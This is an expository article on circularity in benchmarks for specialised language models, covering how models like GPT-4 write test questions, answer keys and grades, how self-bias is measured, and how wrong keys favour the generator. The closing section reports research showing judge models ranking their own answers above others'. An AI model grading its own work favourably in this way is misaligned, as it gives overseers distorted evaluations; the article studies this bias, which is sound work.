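# GPT-4-generated questions in test sets for specialised language models: circularity and the role of human-annotated items

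## Where the questions in a specialised model's test set come from

A specialised model is a language model that its developers have trained further on the texts or tasks of one field, such as telecommunications, cybersecurity or astronomy. To learn whether the extra training helped, they compare it with general models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, on a test set of questions from that field. An item is a question together with its recorded answer and any answer options. For a closed question, the recorded answer is called the key, and a program can mark responses by matching them to it. A free-text question has a reference answer instead, and marking a response means deciding how close it comes to that answer. Developers now often leave this decision to a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers.

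Language models write many of the questions too. A developer gives a strong general model, called the generator, a page of a technical standard and asks it for questions about the page. Many test sets combine these items with questions from exams or databases and with questions that people wrote or corrected. An item's provenance is whether it was generated by a model, extracted from a document, or written or annotated by a person. A pooled score is one average over all items, regardless of provenance.

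Test sets that include model-generated questions risk circularity. If the same model, or a close relative, shapes both the test and the system tested, the score partly measures their resemblance. The model that generated the questions may also be tested on them, grade the responses, or have served as the teacher model, whose outputs developers used to train the specialised model. How much any of this changes a score depends on what the generator contributed to each item, which varies considerably between test sets.

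### Why small fields mix their sources

In some subjects, test questions can be taken from existing exams. For *Domain Mastery Benchmark* (2023), a group at Fudan University collected more than 100,000 questions from Chinese graduate entrance examinations and about a million from university mid-terms and finals.

Telecommunications had no comparable stock. Maatouk, Ayed and colleagues (2023) wanted *TeleQnA* to cover the field's standards, research and vocabulary, and they drew on about 25,000 pages of source material. They considered having people write the questions but decided against it because questions, answers and explanations all take expert knowledge to write, no team of experts could cover every subfield, and wrong options that would tempt an informed reader are hard to invent. Crowdsourcing, the usual way to get a large number of questions, would not have supplied the expertise.

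Nuclear engineering had a test set, NuclearQA, but it contained only 100 questions, written by human experts, and people had to grade the responses on a five-step scale. A score based on 100 items is imprecise. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of its score on n items is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), or 4.6 percentage points for 100 items and less than half a point for 10,000. Two models with true accuracies of 70% and 75% would score in the wrong order on the 100-item test about one time in five, if their errors were independent.

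*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) is a larger successor built at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It follows the usual reasoning for small fields: expert questions are good but too expensive to fill a test of useful size, so it also needs generated ones, which are cheap but uneven in quality. Experts supplied some of the yes-or-no questions. The 206 numerical questions came from exercises in a nuclear engineering textbook. Meta's Llama 3 70B wrote the 283 short-answer questions and the rest of the yes-or-no questions from the textbook's chapters, and people then removed the incomplete and ambiguous ones. The test has 1,239 items, about twelve times as many as its predecessor. Because the 750 yes-or-no questions come from both experts and Llama, accuracy on them is an average over two sources.

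### Generating items from documents

To generate test items, developers split the documents into passages, prompt a model with one passage at a time to write a question, a correct answer and some wrong options, and then filter the output.

SecEval, a 2023 cybersecurity set with 2,126 multiple-choice questions, follows this method and uses GPT-4 at almost every step. Its developers started from openly licensed textbook material used at Berkeley and MIT, official security documentation for Apple, Android and Windows systems, and industry standards such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They split each text according to its structure, with one passage per section of a textbook and one per technique in ATT&CK. They sampled from sources that were too long, taking the 25 most common types and 175 random others from a catalogue of software weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote the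 questions, then revised or dropped those that were too simple or made no sense without the passage. Finally, GPT-4 answered each question with the passage in view, and the developers discarded every item where its answer differed from the key. Their published procedure lists no human review.

TeleQnA used a similar process but involved more people. The question generator and an automatic checker, the validator, both ran on GPT-3.5, which Maatouk and colleagues chose over GPT-4 because it was cheaper and its questions were of comparable quality. The generator received a segment of a document and returned multiple-choice questions, each with an answer key and an explanation that usually pointed to sentences in the text. The validator received the question, the options and the same segment, but not the key or the explanation, and picked an option. The question was kept if that option matched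 the key.

A simple program then removed questions that mentioned a "figure" the reader could not see. It also shuffled the answer options, because GPT-3.5 tended to put the right answer first. A telecommunications expert then reviewed each remaining question and decided whether to keep it. To find duplicates, the developers converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar questions. People then removed the duplicates from each group and checked quality again. This left 10,000 items: 4,500 from research publications, 2,000 from research overviews, 2,000 from technical specifications, 1,000 from overviews of standards and 500 on vocabulary.

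In both sets, the automatic check is whether two runs of the same model agree. This catches cases where the generator wrote a wrong answer key that it could have got right, but misses any mistake the model makes in both runs. It also limits the test set to questions that the same model answered as keyed while reading the passage.

On TeleQnA, the selection did not put the generator first. Without the passages, GPT-3.5, which had written the questions, answered 67.3% of them correctly, while GPT-4 answered 74.9%. On SecEval the generator's family did take the top places, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring 79.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 62.1%. But the other eight models were small open models with six or seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 Turbo would have beaten them by a wide margin whoever had written the questions. Raw rankings like these cannot show whether a generator has an advantage.

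Later filters check for other faults. For *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test on videos of online tutoring, GPT-5 wrote 2,400 candidate questions from descriptions of the clips. The researchers then posed each question with only its wording and answer options, to find those a model could answer from surface cues. After two validators compared the questions with the evidence and experts reviewed a sample, 1,322 questions were left.

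Wrong options can be drawn from structured data instead of being generated by a language model. For *TeleCom-Bench*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a graph of network faults in which each chain runs from a symptom through an intermediate mechanism to a root cause and a solution. They took wrong options from parallel chains, so each distractor names a real cause of another fault. A language model still checks that the options are plausible.

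### Extracting items from exams and databases

The simplest kind of extraction copies a question and its answer key whole. The Fudan group did this. Its twenty annotators, all graduate students, added subject labels and marked the questions that needed a picture or a recording, which the group then excluded. They did not write or answer any questions. A machine translation system produced the English versions. *TRACE* (2026), a study of language models in business software, used questions that experts had written for people preparing for certification exams. It kept the 454 that concerned the two product domains it studied and reported the score on them separately from its other test sets.

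Exam questions that circulate in public, or close copies of them, may already be in a model's training data, and the model can then recall the answer without being able to work it out. The Fudan group planned to keep adding new exam questions because of this problem, which is called contamination.

A database offers a way around this problem, because a program can use it to compute questions nobody has asked before. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this to find the month at which a model's financial knowledge ends. One item lists four dates in August 2024 and asks on which of them the S&P 500 share index had its lowest close. The key, 5 August, is computed from the price series without a model's judgement, and the wrong options are other trading days in the same month. A price series cannot yield a question about why a central bank changed course, so only 130 of the 200 questions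 for each month rest on market prices and economic indicators. A generator writes the other 70 from securities analysts' reports, which makes 3,150 of the 9,000 items over the set's 45 months.

A single item can also combine extraction and generation. In *LatestEval*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) made reading questions from newly published papers, news articles and software manuals, starting from the answer. They searched the texts for phrases that tend to introduce a purpose, such as "because" or "aim to", and GPT-4 picked out the purpose as the reference answer. GPT-4 then received that answer with a few question templates written by the researchers, chose the one that fitted best and filled in its gaps. The answer comes from the text's author, the frame of the question from the researchers and the words in the gaps from GPT-4, so "generated" describes only a small part of the item's origin.

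### What people do: write, answer or check

The label "human-annotated" is even looser. It can mean that a person wrote the question, wrote the answer key, or only checked a completed item.

Whoever writes a test's questions decides what in the field is worth asking. *IntrAgent* (2026) introduces a test on scientific papers, with all questions and answers written by experts. Each expert listed familiar papers, picked five at random, and wrote questions that a reader in the field would want such a paper to answer, along with the correct answer and the wrong options. The wrong options use numbers and concepts from the paper that resemble the answer, or conventions common elsewhere in the field.

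*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model behind Yandex's assistant, describes medical and legal tests that use a second, independent answer to check each reference answer. One expert writes a question and its answer. A second expert answers the question without seeing the first expert's answer, and a third reviews any disagreements and, where necessary, rewords the question or corrects the reference answer. Models still influence the content, because the experts build their questions from factual errors in language models' answers to real users' queries. The developers collected those answers from several in-house and outside models so that the test would not concentrate on one model's weaknesses.

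Checking a finished item takes the least work of the three jobs and is the most common one in generated sets. *CyberMetric*, a cybersecurity set that GPT-3.5 wrote from standards and books, reports over 200 hours of it. The checker usually has the proposed answer and some supporting text, and only has to find a fault. In TeleQnA the expert saw the question, the options, the generator's explanation and the source passage. An expert who sees all of this can easily spot a garbled question but is poorly placed to notice that another option is equally defensible.

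One example question from Maatouk and colleagues concerns the energy advantages of a data centre on a high-altitude platform. The keyed answer is that it saves cooling energy and harvests solar energy. Another option, that it uses renewable energy and offsets carbon emissions, is also true, as they acknowledge, but the keyed answer is more informative. They removed some questions of this kind and deliberately kept others to test fine discrimination. An expert who wrote a key from scratch might have chosen a different answer, and the procedure would not have revealed this.

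Checks also differ in how many questions they cover and what the checkers may change. In FinCutBench, three experts judged a sample of 126 finished questions from the analysts' reports. For *TSNBench* (2026), a test on networks that must deliver data at guaranteed times, five specialists revised 185 generated questions and removed 387. A specialist who rewrites a question becomes partly its author, but a question approved unchanged keeps the generator's wording and topic.

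### Two mixed sets taken apart

GPT-4 can contribute to a test set that is described as manually annotated, as it did with the InstructIE test set of 2023. This set covers general information extraction rather than a single field. A model receives a text and an instruction, such as a request for the main features of some fruits, and returns a table. *Instruct and Extract* (Jiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes the set's 150 samples as manually annotated. Four student annotators did write every instruction and finalise every table, but GPT-4 helped at three points in the process.

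GPT-4 first proposed 1,000 instructions across many domains, and people picked 150 to guide the search for texts. The annotators found matching real texts on the web for 119 of them. GPT-4 wrote the texts for the other 31, in areas such as medical records where real texts would raise privacy problems. GPT-4 then drafted three tables for each sample, which the annotators could edit or merge into the reference answer. A second person reviewed each sample and discussed it with the annotator until they agreed.

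Jiao and colleagues labelled every sample "retrieve" or "generate" according to where its text came from, so anyone can score a model separately on the 119 samples in one group and the 31 in the other. The label does not show where the tables came from, though. An annotator who starts from three GPT-4 drafts may keep GPT-4's choice of columns, even when every cell is correct, and this could have happened in any of the 150 samples.

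*MITRE-SAGE* (Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani, August 2026) introduces MITRE-QA, a set of 3,000 cybersecurity items in eight tasks, drawn mostly from ATT&CK and from public catalogues of software flaws and attack patterns. The researchers adapted two of the tasks, with 750 items, from existing sources. For five of the six new tasks, a program filled hand-made templates from the catalogues. The sixth asks the model to identify a flaw or attack pattern from its description, and GPT-4.1 wrote its questions from the relevant documents. People wrote the answer keys for the new multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers for the free-text ones using the supporting documents. Two of the three researchers then validated every item.

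A count by task shows that GPT-4.1 supplied the question for 500 items and the reference answer for another 1,000, so it contributed to half of the set. It was also one of the models tested. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini graded the free-text responses. The correctness score weights GPT-4.1 mini's factual verdict at 0.75 and the similarity between the embeddings of the response and the reference answer at 0.25.

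The test set was not built to separate knowledge of the subject from resemblance to the reference answers, so the scores cannot show how much circularity helped GPT-4.1. Among the four models that answered without outside documents, GPT-4.1 had the highest correctness on all three tasks that used its own reference answers, for instance 0.353 against 0.310 for the runner-up on questions about the attributes of catalogue entries. It came third on the one free-text task whose answers came from an earlier dataset, with 0.519 against 0.577 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Circularity would produce this pattern, but two other results weaken that explanation. GPT-4.1 also led the same four models on every multiple-choice task, including those where the questions came from templates and people supplied the answer keys, so it probably knew the catalogues better. The researchers' own system, which runs on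 Qwen models and looks things up, also easily beat GPT-4.1 on all three tasks that used GPT-4.1's reference answers.

### Which models write the questions now

In 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 usually generated the questions, with GPT-3.5 as the cheaper option. Recent test sets use a much wider range of models. *TSNBench*, from May 2026, split the writing among Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Yuchi and colleagues were still using Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, in June 2026. MITRE-QA used GPT-4.1, and *VIRA-Bench*, from October, used GPT-5. The newest model is GPT-6.1-Sol-High, which wrote the questions that the experts reviewed for FinCutBench in November.

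The older evidence dates from a time when most of the concern about generated tests was about OpenAI's model, and a specialised model with no connection to OpenAI could be considered independent of the generator. That independence is harder to assume when open models such as Llama and Qwen write the questions, because developers often build specialised models on those same families. A stronger generator probably makes fewer plain mistakes, which helps with wrong answer keys but does not address resemblance.

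### Where one model can enter

The path from a document to a score looks like this:

document → question → key or reference answer → tested model's response → grade

A second path joins it from the side:

training data → tested model → response

One model can enter at four points on these paths.

- At the question, it chooses the topic and the wording, and usually the wrong options as well.
- At the key or reference answer, it decides what counts as correct, and in free text also what a good answer looks like.
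- At the grade, it decides how much credit a differently worded response gets. Closed questions shut this entrance, because a program compares the chosen option with the key.
- At the training data, as teacher model, it influences what the specialised model knows and how it phrases things before the test begins.

A test set can use a language model at one of these four points without using one at the others. TeleQnA uses a model for the questions and the answer key, backed by experts, but has no judge model. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a defence project from September 2026, uses models at all four points. A single pipeline of language models turned American military doctrine and defence news into questions and answers. It produced 255,000 pairs for training and, from 1,200 passages kept out of all training, a pool of 8,163 pairs for testing. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B rewrote the test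 pairs as multiple-choice questions and also wrote the deliberately inferior answers that a later stage of training taught the specialised model to avoid. The specialised model was built from Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the same family. GPT-5 discarded weak test items and then took the test as a reference model, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B graded the free-text responses. Five practitioners from a defence company audited 400 of the finished items.

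Keeping the 1,200 passages out of training guards against contamination, because the specialised model could not learn the answers from those passages. However, it was trained on a quarter of a million questions generated by the same process as the test questions.

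## Why a model scores higher on questions it wrote

Circularity is easiest to isolate in closed questions with a fixed answer key, where no judge model is involved. The generator can still gain an advantage by choosing topics it knows well or phrasing questions in a way that is easy for it to interpret. It may also record a wrong answer in the key and then earn a point by giving the same answer on the test. When the generator also grades free text, a grading bias compounds these advantages, as *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found for machine translation.

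### How to measure self-bias

A high score on a model's own test proves little, since the model may be strong or the test easy. To allow for both, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compare the model with a set of reference models, once on its own test and once on a human-annotated test. The relative score of a model M on a test T is

r(M, T) = a(M, T) ÷ [(a(M₁, T) + a(M₂, T) + … + a(M_K, T)) ÷ K]

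where a(M, T) is the accuracy of M on T, and M₁ to M_K are the K reference models. A relative score of 1 means that M does exactly as well as the average reference model. The self-bias of M is then

B(M) = r(M, T_M) − r(M, T_H)

where M supplied both the questions and the keys of T_M, and people supplied both for T_H, a test of the same kind of task. A model that scores 10% above the reference average on its own test and 2% above it on the human test has a self-bias of 0.08.

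Seven models took part: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, answered all the tests, and served as a reference model for the others. The human benchmarks were MATH, a collection of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The average self-bias, as a fraction of the reference models' average score, was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 70%, these correspond to about 7 and 4 percentage points.

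The result held when the setup changed. With nine more models in the reference pool, the averages were 0.121 and 0.080, and a third task, commonsense reasoning, gave 0.110. A simpler way of generating the questions gave averages between 0.109 and 0.143 on the three tasks. Each test had only 50 items per sub-task, so the figure for any single model is noisy, but the averages are all positive.

Dividing by the reference average does not fully correct for difficulty. Suppose a strong and a weak model score 60% and 40% on a hard test, and 90% and 80% on an easy one. If the strong model wrote the hard test and the weak model the easy one, their relative scores on their own tests are 1.20 and 0.94. The average is 1.07, which looks like a self-bias of 0.07 although neither model gained an advantage from writing its own test. Some of the measured 0.103 could have arisen this way if the stronger models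 wrote harder tests.

### Problems with the human yardstick

Some of the seven models scored lower on almost every generated test, sometimes including the one they wrote, than their results on the human tests would predict. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination. If a model saw MATH problems in training, its score on that human test is too high relative to the other models, so its self-bias is underestimated. The other models' relative scores on MATH are then too low, so their self-bias is overestimated.

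A statistical test for contamination flagged two of the seven models in mathematics (DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B) and four in language understanding (the same two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The test predicts each model's score on the human set from its scores on synthetic sets, and an unexpectedly high score on the human set counts as a sign of contamination. This is largely the same pattern the test was meant to explain, so the result would look much the same if the synthetic sets underrated these models for some other reason.

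The average self-bias is more reliable than the figures for individual models. When the same seven models are both tested and used as references, their relative scores on any one test must average exactly 1, even if some models have memorised its questions. The average self-bias is therefore the average relative score on the models' own tests minus 1, and the human benchmark cancels out. Contamination can shift self-bias between models in this comparison, but it cannot create the average of 0.103.

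MMLU-Pro is also less human-made than the label suggests. According to *MMLU-Pro* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo expanded the questions from four options to ten, and Gemini 1.5 Pro looked for options wrongly marked as incorrect, before experts removed the faulty ones. Models related to both of these were among the seven models. Some wrong answer keys survived. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models and found seven questions on which at least 36 chose the same supposedly wrong option. In six of these questions, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare in a set of more than 12,000 questions, so they matter little for the benchmark as a whole.

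### Separating keys, topics and wording

To find the source of self-bias, Yuan and colleagues started with the human test, had the model supply one component at a time, and measured how much its relative score rose. Hiring people to rewrite and answer questions for every combination was impractical, so the topic experiment used OpenAI's o3-mini instead.

| Ingredient from the tested model | Questions | Keys | Mathematics | Language understanding |
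|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Human, reworded by the model | Human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topics | The model's, reworded by o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Keys | Human | The model's | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Everything (self-bias) | The model's | The model's | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Letting the model supply the answer keys had by far the largest effect, making up 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Wording and topics each added 0.025 or less, which is under two points when the reference average is 70%.

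The parts add up to more than the total self-bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics, and 0.068 against 0.058 in language understanding), so those percentages are not shares of it. One reason is that each question is worth only one point, so familiar wording adds nothing if the model would have answered correctly anyway because it knows the topic well. The answer-key experiment may also overstate the effect, because the model had to supply keys for human-written questions, many of them hard, and it may get more of those wrong than keys for questions it wrote itself.

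The topic figure is the least certain. The answer keys in that experiment came from o3-mini, which makes mistakes, and two of the seven models come from the same developer as o3-mini. Any errors they share with o3-mini would count as an advantage from choosing the topic. The experiment that changed only the answer keys does not have this problem, and it largely avoids the difficulty problem because the questions stay the same.

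A later experiment supports the ranking of causes less strongly. When each generator revised its answer keys after seeing the other models' answers, self-bias in mathematics fell only from 0.121 to 0.111, a smaller drop than when the models reworded one another's questions. The drop may have been small because the revision fixed few keys. According to o3-mini, 87.7% of the keys were correct before the revision and 89.2% after.

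### How wrong keys reward the generator

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 100 of them have wrong answer keys, slightly fewer than the 12% found using o3-mini in the generated mathematics tests. Suppose also that the model that wrote the test and a rival model are equally accurate on the subject. Each gives the right answer to 795 questions, including 765 of the 900 with correct keys.

| | Generator | Rival |
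|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 900 items with correct keys | 765 | 765 |
| Correct answers on the 100 items with wrong keys (no credit) | 30 | 30 |
| Answers that match a wrong key (credit) | 60 | 15 |
| True accuracy | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Score | 82.5% | 78.0% |

The generator repeats 60 of its own mistakes and gets credit for all of them, while the rival happens to match 15. Two equally good models therefore end up 4.5 points apart. For models that do equally well on the correctly keyed items, the gap is

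gap = w × (m_G − m_R) = 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.15) = 0.045

where w is the share of items with wrong keys, and m_G and m_R are the shares of those keys that the generator and the rival match. If the reference set were the generator and six such rivals, the generator's self-bias would be 0.049, a little below the average in language understanding.

The example shows that wrong keys add random error and also favour the generator, because its mistakes when writing keys resemble its mistakes when answering. If both models matched wrong keys equally often, those keys would distort their scores without favouring either.

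Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a particular question, and let there be T models. If each model is marked against a key it drew from its own distribution, the expected score, averaged over models, is

E₁ = (1/T) Σᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y)²

If the key instead comes from a model picked at random, it is

E₂ = (1/T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y pᵢ(y) pⱼ(y)

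Subtracting gives

E₁ − E₂ = (1/(2T²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

On average, models agree with their own answer keys at least as often as with keys from the group, because the difference between the two rates is a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. The difference is zero only if all the models have the same answer probabilities.

A model does not always score higher on questions it wrote. Suppose one model picks option A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, while another always picks A. The first matches its own key 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and the second model's key 60% of the time. Average agreement is still higher for models scored on their own keys (76%) than across all four pairings of model and key (68%), because the second model always matches its own key.

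The proof also assumes that a model writes a key the same way it answers a question. This assumption fits BenchMaker, the method that Yuan and colleagues used to generate most of their tests. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduced BenchMaker, which starts from a description of the task, with no source document. The generator writes a question, its reasoning, the options and a key, checking each step. It then answers the question several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the two lines of reasoning and chooses between them.

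Like the automatic checks behind SecEval and TeleQnA, this misses mistakes that the model makes every time. The wrong answer keys that remain are therefore likely to match the model's own answers when it takes the test.

### When other models make the same mistakes

The rival's errors in the example overlapped unusually little with the key's. It answered 70 of the 100 wrongly keyed items incorrectly, but only 15 of those answers matched the key. Picking at random among the three wrong options on those 70 items would have produced about 23 matches.

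Real models share many more mistakes than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question on its legal test chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

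If the rival agreed with the wrong keys on 42% of its 70 errors, it would match about 30 and score 79.5%, so the generator would lead by 3 points. At 60%, it would match 42 and score 80.7%, and the lead would be 1.8 points. At 87%, the lead would disappear. These rates come from ordinary test questions and may not be exactly the same for wrong keys in generated tests, but they suggest that 4.5 points is a somewhat high estimate of the lead over an equally accurate rival.

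When other models share the generator's mistakes, the harm shifts mostly to a model that answers correctly where the others go wrong, as a good specialised model should. Suppose such a model answers the same 765 items correctly as the other two models, gives the correct answer to 80 of the 100 wrongly keyed items, and matches the key on 10 more. Its true accuracy is 84.5%, five points above the generator's, but its score is 77.5%, five points below the generator's.

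Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for human-written questions. Models less accurate than the one supplying the key scored too high, especially if they came from the same company as that model, and more accurate models scored too low. Models also shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. In an extreme case, two Llama models built on the same text model gave the same answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. A specialised model built from a close relative of the generator could therefore gain almost as much from wrong keys as the generator does.

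### The astronomy test that did not visibly favour Gemini

For *AstroMLab 1*, Ting, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 4,425 multiple-choice questions about astronomy, five for each of 885 articles published in the *Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics* between 1963 and 2023. They gave Gemini the full text of each article, about 40 pages on average. They told it to write questions that made sense without the article, keep the four options similar in length, and cite the paragraphs that supported the answer it marked as correct. The models taking the test did not see the articles.

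Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 77.6%, behind GPT-4o at 80.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 85.0%. Ting and colleagues concluded that the questions "do not visibly favor Gemini models", since Gemini did worse than models they considered equivalent. The comparison included the model that wrote the questions. *AstroMLab 2* (Pan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) identifies it as Gemini-1.5-Pro-001 and gives the same score for that version.

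As with TeleQnA and SecEval, though, the ranking alone is weak evidence of whether Gemini was overrated, because an overrated model can still rank below better ones. If 5% of the keys were wrong, and Gemini and its rivals matched those wrong keys at the rates in the worked example, Gemini would score 2.25 points higher than an equally good rival. Without that advantage it would have scored about 75.4%, still behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

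The three models average 81.0%, which gives Gemini a relative score of 0.96. If the models were equivalent, Gemini's self-bias would be −0.04. But the judgement that they were equivalent came from general benchmarks, and Gemini may know less astronomy than the other two. Distinguishing negative self-bias from weaker knowledge of astronomy would take a human-annotated astronomy test, or a second set of questions that another model wrote from the same articles.

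Two other checks address wrong keys more directly. Ting and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the questions where the strongest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the keyed answer. This should remove most wrong keys that came from Gemini's mistakes, except those Claude shared. Their conclusions did not change significantly, but they do not report whether Gemini's lead or deficit changed. A researcher also read dozens of the questions that Claude missed and found some faulty, but judged most to be sound.

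In *AstroMLab 4*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) later used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to remove questions that depended on details of one article, such as a particular numerical result, and to revise questions that mentioned the article unnecessarily. Most models scored higher on the resulting 3,846 items than on the original set.

| Model | 4,425 items | 3,846 items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (generator) | 77.6% | 80.5% | +2.9 |
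| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.6% | 78.8% | +5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 74.5% | 77.8% | +3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | +4.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 82.8% | +2.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.7% | 85.0% | +2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (cleaner) | 85.0% | 86.4% | +1.4 |

If the removed items had given Gemini 1.5 Pro a special advantage, its score should have risen less than the other models' scores after the clean-up. Its gain was near the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the least, so there is no sign that it cleaned the test in its own favour. But the clean-up did not target wrong answer keys, so any that favoured Gemini could still be in the test.

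GPT-5.2, a newer model, matched 89.4% of the answer keys on the cleaned set. Unless it shares many of Gemini's errors, at most about one key in ten is wrong, and probably fewer, because GPT-5.2 must make some mistakes too. Asking astronomers to answer the questions would not settle which keys are wrong. Professional astronomers score about 67%, so when one of them disagrees with a key, the key is often right.

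### Why astronomy might differ

The clearest difference is that Gemini could read the answers in the source articles when it wrote the keys, but had to rely on memory when it took the test. Its mistakes in the two situations therefore need not match, which breaks the assumption behind the proof. Having the articles should also make wrong keys rarer, though nobody has measured how many there are.

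Some of the remaining wrong keys may also come from outdated articles, since Ting and colleagues warn that questions from older reviews may have outdated answers. In such cases, Gemini has copied a wrong claim from the article. Any model that learned the old view from the astronomical literature can match the key as easily as Gemini can, so the error lowers the scores of models that give the current answer without giving Gemini an advantage.

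The articles also restricted Gemini's choice of topics. It could pick five points from each review but had to cover all 885 reviews. With BenchMaker, the generator makes its own list of topics from the task description and can drift towards subjects it knows well. Even there, the measured effect of topic choice was small, so topic choice probably explains little of the difference.

The type of question may matter more. De Haan and colleagues say that the astronomy questions mainly test recall, and found that letting models reason at length before answering did not help most models. A mathematics problem requires a chain of steps, and a model that makes an error when writing the answer key may repeat it when answering. That would fit the finding that self-bias was higher in mathematics than in language understanding. But the type of question cannot be the whole explanation, because self-bias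 in commonsense reasoning was 0.110, almost as high as in mathematics, and commonsense questions do not need long derivations.

Both results could also be correct. Yuan and colleagues' average of 0.058 across seven generators is compatible with some individual models having little or no self-bias, so one generator's rank on one test does not contradict it.

### What a stronger check looks like

A stronger check has two models each write a test from the same material, and both models take both tests. For a generator G and a rival R, it compares

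[a(G, T_G) − a(R, T_G)] − [a(G, T_R) − a(R, T_R)]

The first bracket is G's lead on its own test, and the second is its lead on the rival's test. If G is simply the better or worse model, the two leads should be similar and the result close to zero. A positive result means at least one of the models does relatively better on its own questions. The astronomy test gives only the first bracket, which is −2.8 points for Gemini against GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had written questions from the same articles and Gemini had trailed by 7 points on those, the result would be +4.2, even though Gemini trailed GPT-4o on both tests.

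*RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how sensitive models are to the situation when social roles conflict, comes closer to this design. GPT-4.1 wrote the original version and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a second. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive model on both, so GPT-4.1 did not come first even on its own questions. This is better evidence than a single ranking, but the paper's argument depends on which model came first. GPT-4.1 could have been closer to Gemini on the version GPT-4.1 wrote and still have ranked below it. The test also measures sensitivity rather than agreement with an answer key, so wrong keys, the largest source of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, may play no part in it.

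*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to many models. Six to eight models wrote tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and ten to twelve models answered them. About 15,000 items passed the quality checks. For each answering model, the researchers subtract its average score on tests by other companies' models from its average on tests by its own company's models. Unlike the relative score that Yuan and colleagues use, this difference does not adjust for difficulty, so if a company's models write easy tests, the result would look like an advantage for that company's models. The advantage on tests written by the same model, or by models from the same company, varied from one set of tests to another.

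## When the model that writes the questions also grades the answers

With free-text items, the same model can write the question and the reference answer and then grade the responses. Suppose the question is why a phone lost its connection while moving between two cells, and the reference answer is that a particular timer ran out. One response names the timer, while another describes the same failure in other words and adds a second possible cause. The judge model has to decide whether the paraphrase is close enough and whether the extra cause is useful or wrong.

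A wrong reference answer does the same kind of damage as a wrong key. But a correct one can favour the generator too, because the generator chose which terms to use, how much detail to give and what to leave out. If it makes the same choices when it takes the test, its response will resemble the reference answer more closely than an equally good response from another model does. Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that grades from a closely related judge do not separate sounding like a language model from giving people the information they need, and proposes that human experts decide what information counts.

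*DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method in which a language model writes the question-and-answer pairs for grading long reports, uses models from two families, Claude and Llama, to guard against circularity. MITRE-QA had no such separation, since a smaller version of GPT-4.1 graded GPT-4.1's responses. How much that matters depends on how strongly judge models favour their own work.

### Self-preference in judge models

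Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to grade its own responses more favourably than they deserve. Because good work also earns high grades, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions that practising American physicians had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The measure for each answer is

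bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive number means that a model ranks its own answers higher than the other judges do. All eight models had positive numbers, from +0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average of +1.22. Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

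Sol may have been right about some of them. A model presumably writes the kind of answer it would grade highly, and physicians might agree with Sol more than with the other judges. Ansari and colleagues have not completed their physician review, so for now the other models' grades are the only basis for comparison.

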